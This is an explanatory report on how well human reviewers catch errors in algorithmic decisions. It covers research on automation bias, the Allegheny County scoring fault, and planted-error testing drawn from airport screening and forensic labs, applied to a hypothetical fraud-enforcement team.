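Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty of them restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input. He argues that all of them assume an ability to oversee algorithms that people mostly lack. In the studies he cites, people reject accurate predictions and follow inaccurate ones, so giving them more freedom to override an algorithm does not guarantee that they will do so correctly. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several US jurisdictions made the opposite error, often detaining defendants whom a risk tool had recommended releasing.

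Green's explanation is that agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions. He considers checking a prediction harder than making one unaided.

His other main claim is that a human reviewer makes a faulty system look acceptable and shifts the blame when it fails. After Detroit police arrested a man because of an incorrect facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the companies that made the system blamed its operators. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Part of this claim would hold even if reviewers caught every error, because an accurate system can still be unjust, for example if a city uses it for surveillance that violates people's rights.

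Green proposes that agencies justify a system in a written report before adopting it, rather than simply remove the reviewers. An agency would have to show that the decision is suitable for an algorithm, that the algorithm is trustworthy, and that people can oversee it. The evidence on oversight would come from experiments with laypeople and then with practitioners, and the agency would keep monitoring overrides after adoption. The public or an elected body would have to approve the report before the agency could use the system. In a policy brief for the German research institute ZEW, Walter (2023) similarly recommends that nobody rely on human oversight if tests show it fails to prevent harm.

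Green's proposal puts the burden of proof on the agency, which controls the design and is best placed to test it. But if the agency responds to a failed test by removing the reviewers and keeping the algorithm, even the errors that a mediocre reviewer would catch will be missed. The proposal avoids this only if the agency must also improve or abandon the algorithm, as Green recommends for algorithms that need frequent overrides.

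His explanation is also less damaging to enforcement reviews than it first appears. Marlow's reviewer only has to recognise the cases where she has information that the classifier lacks, such as that the seller's login came from an unfamiliar city. She could catch some of the classifier's errors even if it predicts fraud better than she does across all accounts.

A review by Vaccaro and others, which Wilson and colleagues cite, gives some support to his pessimism. Across more than a hundred studies, people and AI together performed worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision tasks, while creative tasks showed gains. Combinations also tended to lose when the AI was better than the people and to gain when it was not, so Wilson and colleagues warn that better models may lead to poorer results.

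This is a demanding benchmark. If a classifier is right in 95% of cases, reviewers alone in 85%, and both together in 93%, the combination counts as a loss even though it is eight points more accurate than the reviewers alone. Overall accuracy also gives equal weight to a wrongful ban and a missed fraudster. Marlow might reasonably accept 93% if the extra mistakes were missed fraudsters and fewer honest sellers lost their accounts.

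### Professionals with a biased adviser

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. The researchers first had 528 members of the public do timed sums and play a game in which they could return borrowed money. Each professional then saw 12 pairs of these people and chose whom to hire or lend to. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

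One group decided alone, a second received grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third received grades from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers did not plant wrong answers, and they told the third group that relying on its AI might lead them to discriminate. The experiment therefore tested whether people would resist a known bias, not whether they could detect a hidden one.

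The professionals followed the two AIs about equally, but neither very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher than the rival's, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. The researchers concluded that this was algorithm aversion, not automation bias.

The advice still changed the results. Professionals without an AI favoured women. With the fair AI, that preference disappeared, and the generic AI led them to discriminate against both women and Italians. People can thus reject much of a machine's advice and still absorb its bias, because a small influence in the same direction, repeated over thousands of choices, changes who gets hired. An organisation that cites a high override rate as evidence of independent review could have the same problem.

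The European Commission's own summaries emphasise different parts of this result. EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while EU Policy Lab (2025) stressed that overseers were just as likely to follow an AI whether or not it was designed to be fair. Both are accurate, but a manager who read only one might conclude that reviewers trust machines too little, or that they trust biased ones too much.

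The incentives limit what the experiment shows about willingness to correct a machine. The generic models were more accurate in the researchers' checks, and the professionals earned more by picking better performers, so resisting the bias could cost them money. The setup is still partly realistic. In interviews with 13 of the participants, professionals said they represented their employer's perspective and expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

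A pair of experiments on public-sector decisions came closer to testing whether people detect errors. Participants saw an algorithm's or a human expert's prediction of a teacher's performance, which contradicted other evidence about the teacher. The researchers found no automation bias. The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background, and participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. The source of the prediction, algorithm or expert, made no significant difference.

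The researchers call this selective adherence. It matters for enforcement because an overall catch rate can hide it. Suppose that a quarter of Marlow's wrongful suspensions involve sellers with foreign names, and that reviewers catch 40% of these but 80% of those involving sellers with local names. The overall catch rate would be 70% (0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 40%). To find the gap, a tester would have to calculate the rate for each group, and would need enough wrongful suspensions in each. Kaya and Bogers (2026), who study recruitment software, note that experiments comparing the fairness of people, AI and the two together are still scarce.

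### Why the experiments disagree

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) suggest in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that the type of task helps determine whether automation bias or algorithm aversion prevails. Researchers have mostly studied automation bias in diagnosis, such as identifying a fault in an aircraft or a disease in a patient, where there is a fact to find. Most studies of algorithm aversion have used forecasts of, say, sales or students' grades, where even the best predictor will often be wrong.

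Hiring and lending involve forecasts, so the aversion that Gaudeul and colleagues found fits this pattern. Deciding whether a stranger used the camera seller's account is diagnosis, which suggests that automation bias is the greater danger at Marlow. A proposal to ban someone because they are likely to cheat in future would rest on a forecast. A company with both kinds of proposal can't assume that reviewers who are sceptical of one kind will be sceptical of the other.

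The choice of participants also matters. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports that people at the United States Military Academy had better calibrated views of AI than the general public and were less prone to automation bias. The paper credits training in decision-making and in AI, but that training was not randomly assigned, and the two groups differ in many other ways. Still, the first stage of Green's testing plan uses laypeople, whose results could make trained reviewers look worse than they are. Green treats those tests as a source of ideas and a baseline, and would test practitioners before adoption.

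The paper also finds that reducing automation bias does not automatically reduce algorithm aversion. A reviewer who rejects everything would therefore do well in a trial that uses only wrong proposals. Testers should include correct proposals as well, and report both the share of wrong proposals that reviewers reject and the share of correct ones they approve.

### The faulty scores in Allegheny County

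A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave child-protection staff false risk scores, which researchers could not ethically have done on purpose. Staff at the county's hotline decide whether to "screen in" a report of possible neglect or abuse, which means sending it for investigation. From August 2016 they saw a score from 1 to 20 that estimated the risk to the children. If the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home scored 18 or more, the software labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in", and a worker who wanted to close it needed a supervisor's approval.

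Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the software calculated some scores from incorrect inputs. Most of the displayed scores were still right or nearly right. De-Arteaga and colleagues later calculated the scores the software should have displayed, and compared both the displayed and corrected scores with the workers' decisions. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the software was introduced.

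The workers took some account of the tool. They sent about 45% of reports for investigation both before and after its introduction, but chose different ones. Among cases that the correct calculation would label mandatory, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%. Yet their decisions matched the correct scores better than they matched the scores on their screens.

| Cases | Share sent for investigation |
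|---|---|
| Displayed score 11–15, correct score higher | Almost 60% |
| Other cases with a displayed score of 11–15 | About 30% |
| All cases displayed as mandatory | 66% |
| Cases displayed as mandatory by mistake | 57% |

The first two rows are the most encouraging, because their figures would be about the same if the workers had simply followed the score. Later outcomes also support the workers' decisions. After investigation, the county offered services to more than half of the screened-in families in the first row, compared with 15% of those in the second.

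Those workers were correcting scores that were too low. The result was much weaker for scores that were too high, which is where a wrongful action usually starts. Of the cases that the software had wrongly labelled mandatory, workers sent 57% to investigation and closed 43%, compared with 34% closed among all cases with that label. In the lower score bands, the researchers found no clear sign that workers corrected scores that were too high.

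A family with a lower score may still need a visit for reasons that came up in the call, so the 57% is not an error rate. Needing a supervisor's approval may also have discouraged workers from closing cases. But the Allegheny evidence that reviewers protect people from false accusations is the smaller of the two effects.

De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on judges in Maryland who received sentencing recommendations that contained human errors. For violent offences, the judges tended to accept recommendations that were mistakenly lenient and discount those that were mistakenly harsh, so they were better at correcting errors that would have hurt the accused. A hotline worker may fear missing an abused child more than sending an unnecessary investigator, while a judge may be more reluctant to impose an excessive sentence than one that is too lenient. That explanation is speculative, but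 it gives Marlow a reason to ask what happens to a reviewer who lets a fraudster go, and whether anything happens to one who bans an honest seller.

The Allegheny workers also had advantages that many reviewers lack. They heard about the allegation directly and had time to look up the family's history in the county's data system, which still contained the correct information. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff hired after the tool was introduced would have done as well. If the fault had been in the underlying records, as with the broken time clock in the Californian example, looking them up would have made the mistake appear correct.

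The decisions also don't show that anyone noticed the fault. A worker could disregard a score that seemed too low and reach the right answer from the call and the records without suspecting that the software was miscalculating many other scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have discovered the fault if the screen had shown the inputs as well as the score. At Marlow, a reviewer who rejects a proposal for a good reason protects one seller, but the same fault will affect the next seller unless she also reports it and someone looks for a pattern.

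Green acknowledges the Allegheny result and contrasts it with other research in which an algorithm's errors made experts' judgements worse. The Allegheny case shows that people can sometimes correct an algorithm, though one favourable case can't overturn a large body of evidence. It also suggests that, to succeed, reviewers need correct information from a source other than the algorithm's output and time to use it.

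### Why rare errors are harder to catch

Experimenters often include many cases where the machine is wrong, because otherwise they would need thousands of trials to get useful results, but in daily work most proposals may be correct. Psychologists who study visual search have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which they call the low-prevalence effect. For example, a baggage screener who rarely sees weapons is more likely to overlook one than a screener who sees them often.

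One possible reason is that people stop searching sooner. At Marlow, 5% of proposals are wrong, so a reviewer who checks every login history will, on average, find nothing suspicious in 19 cases for each one in which the check could save a seller. After a few weeks, she may stop opening the login history because it takes forty seconds to load.

Another reason is that the same clue justifies less suspicion when errors are rare. Suppose an unfamiliar login city appears in 80% of wrong proposals and in 10% of correct ones, because honest reviewers of the file will also find fraudsters and ordinary sellers who travel. The chance that a proposal with this clue is wrong depends on how common wrong proposals are:

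| | Test with 50% wrong proposals | Daily work with 5% wrong proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals in 1,000 | 500 | 50 |
| Wrong proposals with the clue | 400 | 40 |
| Correct proposals with the clue | 50 | 95 |
| Chance that a proposal with the clue is wrong | 400 ÷ 450 = 89% | 40 ÷ 135 = 30% |

In the test, a reviewer who rejects a proposal only if it is more likely wrong than right would reject every case with the clue and catch 80% of the wrong ones. In daily work, applying the same rule with equal attention, she would approve every such case and catch none of the wrong ones.

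The rule itself is a poor one for penalties. If Marlow considers a wrongful ban *L* times as harmful as wrongly sparing a fraudster, the reviewer should reject a proposal when its chance *p* of being wrong satisfies:

```
p × L > (1 − p) × 1
p > 1 ÷ (1 + L)
```

If a wrongful ban is four times as harmful, the threshold is 20%, and the unfamiliar city is enough reason to reject the ban. If Marlow can suspend new listings while it asks the seller what happened, a lower chance would justify that step. If reviewers are told only to "correct mistakes", each has to choose a threshold, and a reviewer who sees mostly correct proposals may set it too high.

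A catch rate from a test with many errors is therefore likely to overstate what the same people would catch at work. Reviewers may also miss a larger share of errors as the classifier improves. If Marlow reduced wrong proposals from 5% to 1% of 1,000 a week, its reviewers might, for example, go from catching 60% of 50 errors and missing 20 to catching 20% of ten errors and missing eight. Sellers as a group would be safer, even though the approval step had become less effective.

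### Trials of remedies

The most promising remedy in Green's survey is to make people form a preliminary judgement before they see the machine's answer, which improved joint decisions in experiments he cites. At Marlow, the reviewer would read the complaints and the login history, record a provisional decision, and only then see the score and the proposed penalty. This is possible only if the first screen doesn't reveal the machine's answer, as a queue called "proposed bans" does.

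Recording both the provisional and final decisions also shows why reviewers miss errors. Suppose a tester gives a reviewer 40 wrong proposals. She provisionally rejects 30 of them but changes her mind about eight after seeing the machine's score, so she catches 22 and misses 18. She had failed to reject ten of those 18 even before seeing the score, and better information or training might help with them. She had correctly rejected the other eight and then deferred to the machine. If she had seen the score from the start, the tester would know that she had missed some proposals but not why.

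In the studies Green cites, explanations did not help people make better use of predictions, and in some cases made them trust wrong recommendations more, despite being popular with regulators. Some people trusted explanations that had no connection to how the algorithm worked. In another experiment, showing people how a model worked made them less able to detect its errors. This may be because an explanation gives people a reason to agree. For example, if Marlow's screen shows "score raised by eleven new listings at half price", that statement is true even though the seller is innocent.

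This evidence does not rule out every kind of explanation as a remedy. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not tell whether displaying the inputs in Allegheny would have exposed the fault or discouraged workers from opening the original records. A display that highlights what the classifier did not use, such as "login history not used", would direct the reviewer to independent evidence, but Marlow would have to test it separately.

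Green cites research in which training reduced some aspects of automation bias, but the bias persisted after training and after explicit instructions to verify the machine's output. The result from the Military Academy is more hopeful, but it compares two populations, so it can't show how much a training course would help. Marlow could find out by training a randomly chosen half of its reviewers and giving all of them the same cases a month later.

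De-Arteaga and colleagues cite evidence that people show less automation bias when they have to account for their decisions. That leaves open which decisions they should have to explain. Allegheny required a supervisor's approval when workers departed from a mandatory label, and some US systems require a written reason for an override. Green lists both among the practices researchers still need to evaluate. These requirements may prevent careless overrides, but they also make it easier to agree with the machine than to override it.

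An organisation that mainly wants to prevent wrongful actions could reverse the burden and require the reviewer to justify approval by naming a fact, other than the score, that supports the ban. In the camera seller's case, she could cite the four complaints, which are genuine, so the organisation should ask a more specific question, which she could not answer: "What shows that the account holder made these listings?" This design is reasonable to test, but the findings on accountability do not establish that it works.

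### What a short task leaves out

Participants in the hiring experiment made 12 choices, while a reviewer at Marlow may make 300 in a shift and return the next day. Fatigue, boredom and habit have little time to develop in a session of less than an hour. A longer task gives some idea of how the work feels. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked small groups of experts in psychology and computer science to check a language model's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or just under 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the model's typical mistakes or concentrate on borderline cases.

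These workshops were held to design better screens, so they provide no catch rate. They suggest that experts avoid checking everything if they can, and that what they do instead depends on knowing where the machine tends to fail. Reviewing only borderline cases would not have helped the camera seller, whose score of 0.94 was well above the threshold. The grader awarded points, and the tools in Allegheny and the hiring experiment similarly produced scores or grades. A language model can also argue fluently for its answer, and results from studies of scores and grades may not predict how reviewers respond to a written argument.

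Reviewers also learn from the feedback and pressure they get at work. The professionals in the hiring study complained that they had no feedback on whether their decisions or the AI's had turned out well. A reviewer who never hears about successful appeals cannot discover that she approves too many bans. If her manager also asks about it every time she rejects a ban, she learns to approve more. Experimenters can imitate such pressure for an hour, but participants know that nobody will lose an income and that their own jobs are safe.

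These influences can change behaviour long after a system is introduced. Green cites evidence that judges' use of algorithms shifted over time, so he wants agencies to keep monitoring after a successful trial. Marlow can measure its reviewers' habits only during their ordinary work, for example by planting known errors among real proposals.

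## Testing reviewers at work with planted errors and second reviews

A tester can measure how reviewers perform in their daily work by planting errors among real proposals. Marlow's reviewers don't know which case is planted, so they handle it with the same fatigue, habits and pressure as the rest of the queue. The UK regulator's "mystery shopping" is a related idea.

### Building the wrong proposals

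The best source of planted errors is the suspensions that Marlow has already reversed on appeal, because these are real classifier errors that a reviewer approved. A tester copies such a case, changes the names, dates and account numbers, and attaches it to a synthetic seller like those in the software tests. Two experienced colleagues then judge the case separately, and the tester keeps it only if both reject the proposed suspension. Without this step, an error that a reviewer seems to have missed may be a case on which competent people disagree.

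The file must contain a clue to the planted error, such as the login from an unfamiliar city, or a miss won't show whether the reviewer was careful. This requirement makes the results look better than daily work, where some of Marlow's errors leave no clue.

The planted cases should also vary. TSPA's *Content Moderation Quality Assurance*, guidance from a professional association for online safety staff, distinguishes between acting when no action is due and choosing the wrong action. Marlow should therefore plant some cases in which the software proposes a permanent ban but a temporary lock would be right. As in any trial of reviewers, some of the planted proposals should be correct.

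Suppose Marlow adds 20 wrong and 20 correct plants to its 1,000 real proposals each week. The tester spreads them at random over days and reviewers, because reviewers would soon recognize a batch that arrived every Monday at nine. Account numbers, spelling and the buyers' profiles can also reveal a plant. Before the test starts, a few reviewers who will not take part can try to sort a mixed pile into real and planted cases. If they do much better than chance, the tester has to rebuild the plants.

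### Keeping an approved plant from taking effect

Some reviewers will approve the wrong proposals, so Marlow needs two protections. Each planted case uses a synthetic account, with no seller or money behind it. The account service also checks a confidential list of planted case numbers just before it acts. If the case number is on the list, the service records the reviewer's decision and stops. If it cannot read the list, it carries out no suspensions until it can.

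The check that stops planted cases from triggering enforcement should be in the account service, because reviewers could see a marker placed in the queue. The check must also block side effects, such as a fraud warning to the payment provider. Before the test begins, engineers should approve several planted cases themselves and confirm that no enforcement action or side effect follows.

Plants also remain in Marlow's records. An approved plant looks like a real approval that never led to a suspension, so the auditor needs the list of plants for her reconciliation. If Marlow retrains its classifier on reviewers' decisions, it must remove the plants first.

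### How many plants a test needs

If reviewers catch 70 of 100 planted errors, the observed catch rate is 70%, but another 100 plants would probably give a slightly different figure. A standard formula, the score interval, gives the range of true rates that fit the result. With *p* as the observed rate, *n* as the number of plants and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

```
( p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) ÷ ( 1 + z²/n )
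```

| Planted errors | Caught | 95% interval for the true catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 40% to 89% |
| 100 | 70 | 60% to 78% |
| 400 | 280 | 65% to 74% |

A monthly test with ten planted errors therefore gives little information about a reviewer's performance. By chance alone, a reviewer whose true catch rate stays at 70% will catch five or fewer in about 15% of months, and nine or ten in another 15%. A manager could mistake these swings for decline or improvement.

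At 20 planted errors a week, Marlow has 100 after five weeks, which is enough for a rough figure for the whole team. If five reviewers share the queue equally, each has seen only 20.

### Fictional weapons in airport X-rays

The best-documented use of planted errors is in airport security. Threat image projection inserts a prerecorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. The security screener presses a button if she suspects a prohibited item, and the system immediately shows whether it had planted one. If it had, she examines the image again without the planted item, so the real bag still gets checked. Marlow would likewise need reviewers to re-examine the original case if it altered live cases instead of inventing them.

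Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They wanted to know how many images it takes to tell good screeners from weaker ones. Their measure was reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people and not from chance. It rose with the number of images as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts:

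```
r₂ = k × r₁ ÷ ( 1 + (k − 1) × r₁ )
```

Here *r₁* is the reliability of the original test and *r₂* that of a test *k* times as long. A test of about 100 images had a reliability of 0.7 when screeners caught fewer than 90% of them. By the formula, a test of 400 images would have a reliability of about 0.9 (4 × 0.7 ÷ 3.1).

Buser and colleagues consider 0.7 enough for comparing groups or as a first indication. When results can lead to consequences such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. Over the four years, the average catch rate rose, the differences between screeners shrank, and the number of images needed to reach 0.7 rose from 93 to 189. The data cannot show whether this happened because the screeners became more skilled or because they came to know the images.

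The researchers also compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who caught more planted images were also more likely to find the real items. An earlier, smaller study had found this link in only one of its two data sets. But screeners caught a larger share of the planted images than of the real items, so a score of 90% does not mean a screener would stop 90% of real threats.

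One reason may be that some planted images look artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 of them. The screeners judged that 34% had a visible flaw, such as a bomb that passes through the heel of a shoe, or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. They found these problems in 65% of images with loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with a bag or suitcase.

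In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), the same researchers then measured how much the flaws helped 83 screeners who searched these images in a simulated task. Items at odd angles to their surroundings were easier to find, but items that seemed to pass through other objects were not. The researchers estimate that without the odd angles, the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%. Imperfect planted items can therefore still be useful, although the giveaways in a fraud file differ from those in an X-ray image.

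### How airport screening differs from enforcement review

High scores at airports are no evidence that people resist automation bias, because a screener usually searches for a weapon that no machine has pointed out, while Marlow's reviewer checks an accusation that the machine has already made. The consequences of a miss also differ. An innocent seller loses her account if the reviewer misses the machine's error, whereas a screener's miss lets something dangerous through.

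A closer parallel is in Cormier and Fobes (1996), *Test and Evaluation Plan for Threat Image Projection with the CTX 5000*, written for the US Federal Aviation Administration. The CTX 5000 looks for explosives automatically. When it raises an alarm, an operator examines the suspicious region and either clears the bag or sends it for further checks. The plan contains no results, but it defines separate measures for the correct and false alarms that operators uphold. Marlow needs the false-alarm measure. Buser and colleagues could not calculate false alarms at their airport because the system recorded only total rejections, many of them for oversized liquids or laptops left in bags.

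Planting errors also changes what people expect to find. Real bombs are so rare that nearly all the bombs a screener sees are planted, which is meant to counter the low-prevalence effect. At Marlow, 40 planted errors a week would raise the share of wrong proposals only from 5% to 6.7%, so the test would measure reviewers' attention without improving it much.

A planting programme can run for years without anyone learning much from it, as happened at the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA). The TSA was not using planted images in 2003, according to *Airport Passenger Screening*, a report to Congress. *Threat Image Projection*, a later public page from the TSA, described daily planted images as a way to evaluate officers and shape their training. *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US government's audit office (GAO), found that airports had submitted incomplete results for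 every year from 2009 to 2014 and that the TSA had not analysed the data nationally. When the TSA did so in 2017, it concluded that the images helped officers stay alert but did not help it design training.

### Laboratories and content moderation

Forensic laboratories use plants that resemble Marlow's more closely, because each is a complete case file. The Houston Forensic Science Center (2016) had blind tests in five sections, where analysts did not know whether a case was real. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis* reports that the Houston programme submitted 317 blind test cases between September 2015 and July 2018, of which 89 contained no alcohol. These negative samples serve the same purpose as Marlow's wrong proposals, since an analyst who reported alcohol in one would incriminate an innocent driver. The laboratory introduced the tests because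 analysts may work differently when they know they are being tested.

Much less has been published about content moderation. Microsoft's *Reviewer training* says that the company "periodically" checks decisions for consistency. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) describes a "Golden Set" of cases chosen by experts, which Pinterest uses to judge decisions by both people and language models. Such a set supplies the known answers that a planted-error test needs, but to measure daily work, a company would also have to hide the cases in the live queue. Published catch rates from such tests are hard to find.

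### A second reviewer who does not see the first answer

Blind second review tests reviewers on real cases. A second person judges the same file without knowing what the first decided, and a third settles any disagreement. The Houston Forensic Science Center (2015) uses this method in its firearms section. At Marlow, the second reviewer would take a random sample that includes approved suspensions, because any wrongful suspensions the first reviewer missed are among them. If the second review happens before the account service acts, it can also prevent a wrongful suspension.

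A colour in the queue or a note in the file can easily break the blinding by revealing the first answer, and the second reviewer may then simply agree with it. *Statistical Methods for Auditing the Quality of Manual Content Reviews* (2023) examines whether reviewers who can see an earlier result make different errors. Marlow could show the first answer in a randomly chosen half of its second reviews. If reviewers agreed with the first answer in 97% of cases when they saw it and 90% when they didn't, the difference of seven percentage points would measure their deference.

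### Estimating the errors that nobody found

Two blind reviews also make it possible to estimate how many errors both reviewers missed. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from counting wild animals. Suppose two reviewers separately examine the same 1,000 proposals. The first finds 40 wrong ones, the second finds 30, and 24 are on both lists.

The second reviewer found 24 of the first reviewer's 40, or 60%. If she is equally good at finding all the other errors, her 30 are 60% of the total, which must then be 50:

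```
estimated total = 40 × 30 ÷ 24 = 50
```

Together they found 46 different errors (40 + 30 − 24), so about four remain. By the same estimate, the first reviewer caught 80% of the errors and the second caught 60%.

These estimates depend on the two reviewers missing errors independently. Suppose the 1,000 proposals contain another 30 wrong ones in which the thief used the seller's own laptop. The login history looks normal, so neither reviewer can detect them. The lists still contain 40, 30 and 24 errors and the formula still gives 50, but the true total is 80. The first reviewer's catch rate is 50%, not the estimated 80%, and the two reviewers have missed 34 errors, not four.

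The blind spot need not be complete to cause this problem. With *a* and *b* as the two reviewers' true catch rates and *N* as the true total, the estimate is on average roughly:

```
N × ab ÷ ( ab + covariance )
```

The covariance is positive when both reviewers tend to catch the same errors. In the example it is 0.1125, which gives 80 × 0.1875 ÷ 0.30 = 50. The same term underlies Ghanem's ratio for code and its tests. He cites an experiment in which 27 independently written programs often failed on the same inputs, because people with similar training make similar mistakes in the same hard places. Marlow's reviewers share a training course, a screen and a set of files, so Marlow should treat 50 as a probable minimum. The estimate can instead be too high if one reviewer specialises in login histories and the other in complaints, since their lists will then overlap less.

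Planted errors copied from successful appeals can reveal some of the mistakes that reviewers have in common, because the sellers supplied facts that the reviewers lacked. These errors cannot represent the cases of sellers who never appealed.

### Matching each condition of review to an indicator

In the same 2026 article, Ghanem pairs each of seven conditions for effective review with something an organisation can measure. His "seeded faults" are planted errors. The last column applies the idea to Marlow.

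| Condition | Indicator | At Marlow |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Catch rate on seeded faults without the machine's help | Reviewers judge plants with the score and proposed penalty hidden |
| Time | Median review time compared with the time available; length of the queue | Whether most decisions use up the full ninety seconds |
| Information | Fields missing from decision records | Whether the login history was available at the time |
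| Judgement before verdict | Share of decisions recorded before the machine's answer appears; rate of disagreement | Provisional decisions that differ from the proposal |
| Vigilance | Catch rate on seeded faults over time; override rate compared with the machine's measured error rate | Weekly plants, and overrides set against the 5% of proposals that are wrong |
| Organisational independence | Reporting lines; a register of conflicts of interest | Whether the head of the fraud software sets reviewers' targets |
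| Power to halt | Time needed to stop the system in drills | Minutes until all suspensions stop |

Comparing overrides with machine error takes little work and can reveal a serious failure. If 50 of 1,000 proposals are wrong and reviewers override only five, they have caught at most 10% of the errors. Ghanem argues that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing. That is fair over hundreds of cases, but at a 5% error rate, a reviewer who has seen only 20 proposals has a 36% chance of having seen no errors (0.95²⁰).

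Nobody appears to have tried the full set. Ghanem wrote it for software security, reports no experiment and leaves his main claims as hypotheses. One is that, at high volumes, people would catch more errors by auditing a sample of reversible automatic actions than by approving every action. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, independently suggest tracking review time, overrides and the "detection rate of seeded review errors", but they too call their indicators illustrative. The airport studies support using the catch rate on planted errors as an indicator, but they cover a different kind of work.

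### Objections from the people under test

Planted errors deceive staff, who may resent it. Marlow can reduce the deception by announcing the programme and its purpose without revealing which cases are planted. Screeners at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied knew that the system was monitoring them, and Houston announced its programme publicly. Announcing the programme may make reviewers more careful, but if the planting never stops, that extra care becomes part of normal work.

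Plants add to reviewers' workload, which Kasneci and Kasneci list among the drawbacks of such measurement. Forty plants a week take Marlow's reviewers one hour at ninety seconds each, or more than 13 hours at twenty minutes each. Either way, reviewers have 4% more work, not counting the time experts spend building the plants. If Marlow does not add staff to match, real sellers wait longer and reviewers hurry more, so the test worsens the reviewing it is meant to measure.

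Reviewers can also learn to recognize the test cases. Ghanem recommends keeping them confidential and rotating them. The European airport replaced at least 10% of its images every year, and Buser and colleagues advise replacing easy images faster once the average catch rate approaches 90%. They also warn that screeners may assume a bag is safe when the system reports that it planted nothing. Marlow could avoid this by giving feedback at the end of the week instead of after each case, though reviewers would then learn more slowly.

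Using the results for discipline is harder to defend. EU rules require extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports attach rewards or penalties to the scores. Yet in the last half-year that Buser and colleagues studied, the scores would have needed 728 images per screener to reach a reliability of 0.9, and no screener had seen that many. With four wrong plants a week, a reviewer at Marlow would need more than three years to see 728. If she were penalized for missed plants, she would also learn to reject whenever in doubt, and the correct plants would reveal this habit but not prevent it. In the meantime, Marlow can make better use of the results by looking for plants that all five reviewers miss, because the cause is then more likely to be the screen or the instructions than any one reviewer.

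## What data from systems in use show

The override rate is the easiest figure to collect from real cases. Several public bodies and companies have published such figures, but few have measured how often the resulting actions were wrong.

### Reading an override rate

Random rejection can produce the same override rate as careful review. The table compares a careful but imperfect reviewer at Marlow with a colleague who rejects 5% of the same 1,000 proposals at random. Of the 1,000 proposals, 50 are wrong.

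| | Careful reviewer | Random rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong proposals caught | 40 of 50 | 2 or 3 of 50 |
| Correct proposals rejected | 10 | 47 or 48 |
| Share of overrides that were justified | 80% | 5% |
| Wrong suspensions among the 950 approved | 10 | 47 or 48 |

Three quantities determine the override rate. With *e* as the share of proposals that are wrong, *c* as the share of wrong ones that the reviewer catches, and *f* as the share of correct ones that she rejects, it is:

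```
override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f
```

For the careful reviewer this gives 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.0105, or about 5%. For her colleague, *c* and *f* are both 0.05, so the result is also 5%.

Blind second review can supply the independent measure of error that the rate lacks if experienced staff re-examine random samples of both rejected and approved proposals. Twenty rejected proposals from each reviewer are enough to tell these two apart, since about 16 of the proposals the careful reviewer rejected would be wrong, compared with about one of her colleague's. The approved sample has to be larger because errors in it are rarer. In 300 approvals from each reviewer, the experts would find about three wrong ones from the careful reviewer and 15 from her colleague. Marlow needs the approved sample too, because a timid reviewer who rejects only the five most obvious errors would have every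 override confirmed while missing the other 45.

Changes in the rate are just as ambiguous. If it falls from 5% to 2%, the classifier may have improved, or the reviewers may have stopped checking its decisions. If Marlow lowers its threshold from 0.90 to 0.60, the rate will probably rise even if reviewers work exactly as before, because they will see weaker cases.

### The machine's threshold and the human's rejections

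Queensland's phone and seatbelt cameras show how strongly the threshold can affect the figures. Software checks photographs of drivers for possible offences. In 2024 it made 208.4 million assessments and filtered out 98.7% of them, according to the Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025). Staff at the company that runs the cameras reviewed the remaining 2.7 million and sent 137,000 potential offences to the Queensland Revenue Office, where two people review each one. The cameras led to 114,000 fines that year.

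On these figures, the company's staff dropped about 95% of what the software flagged, and the revenue office dropped about 17% of what the company sent. Both percentages are approximate because the counts are rounded and the software can assess the same photograph more than once.

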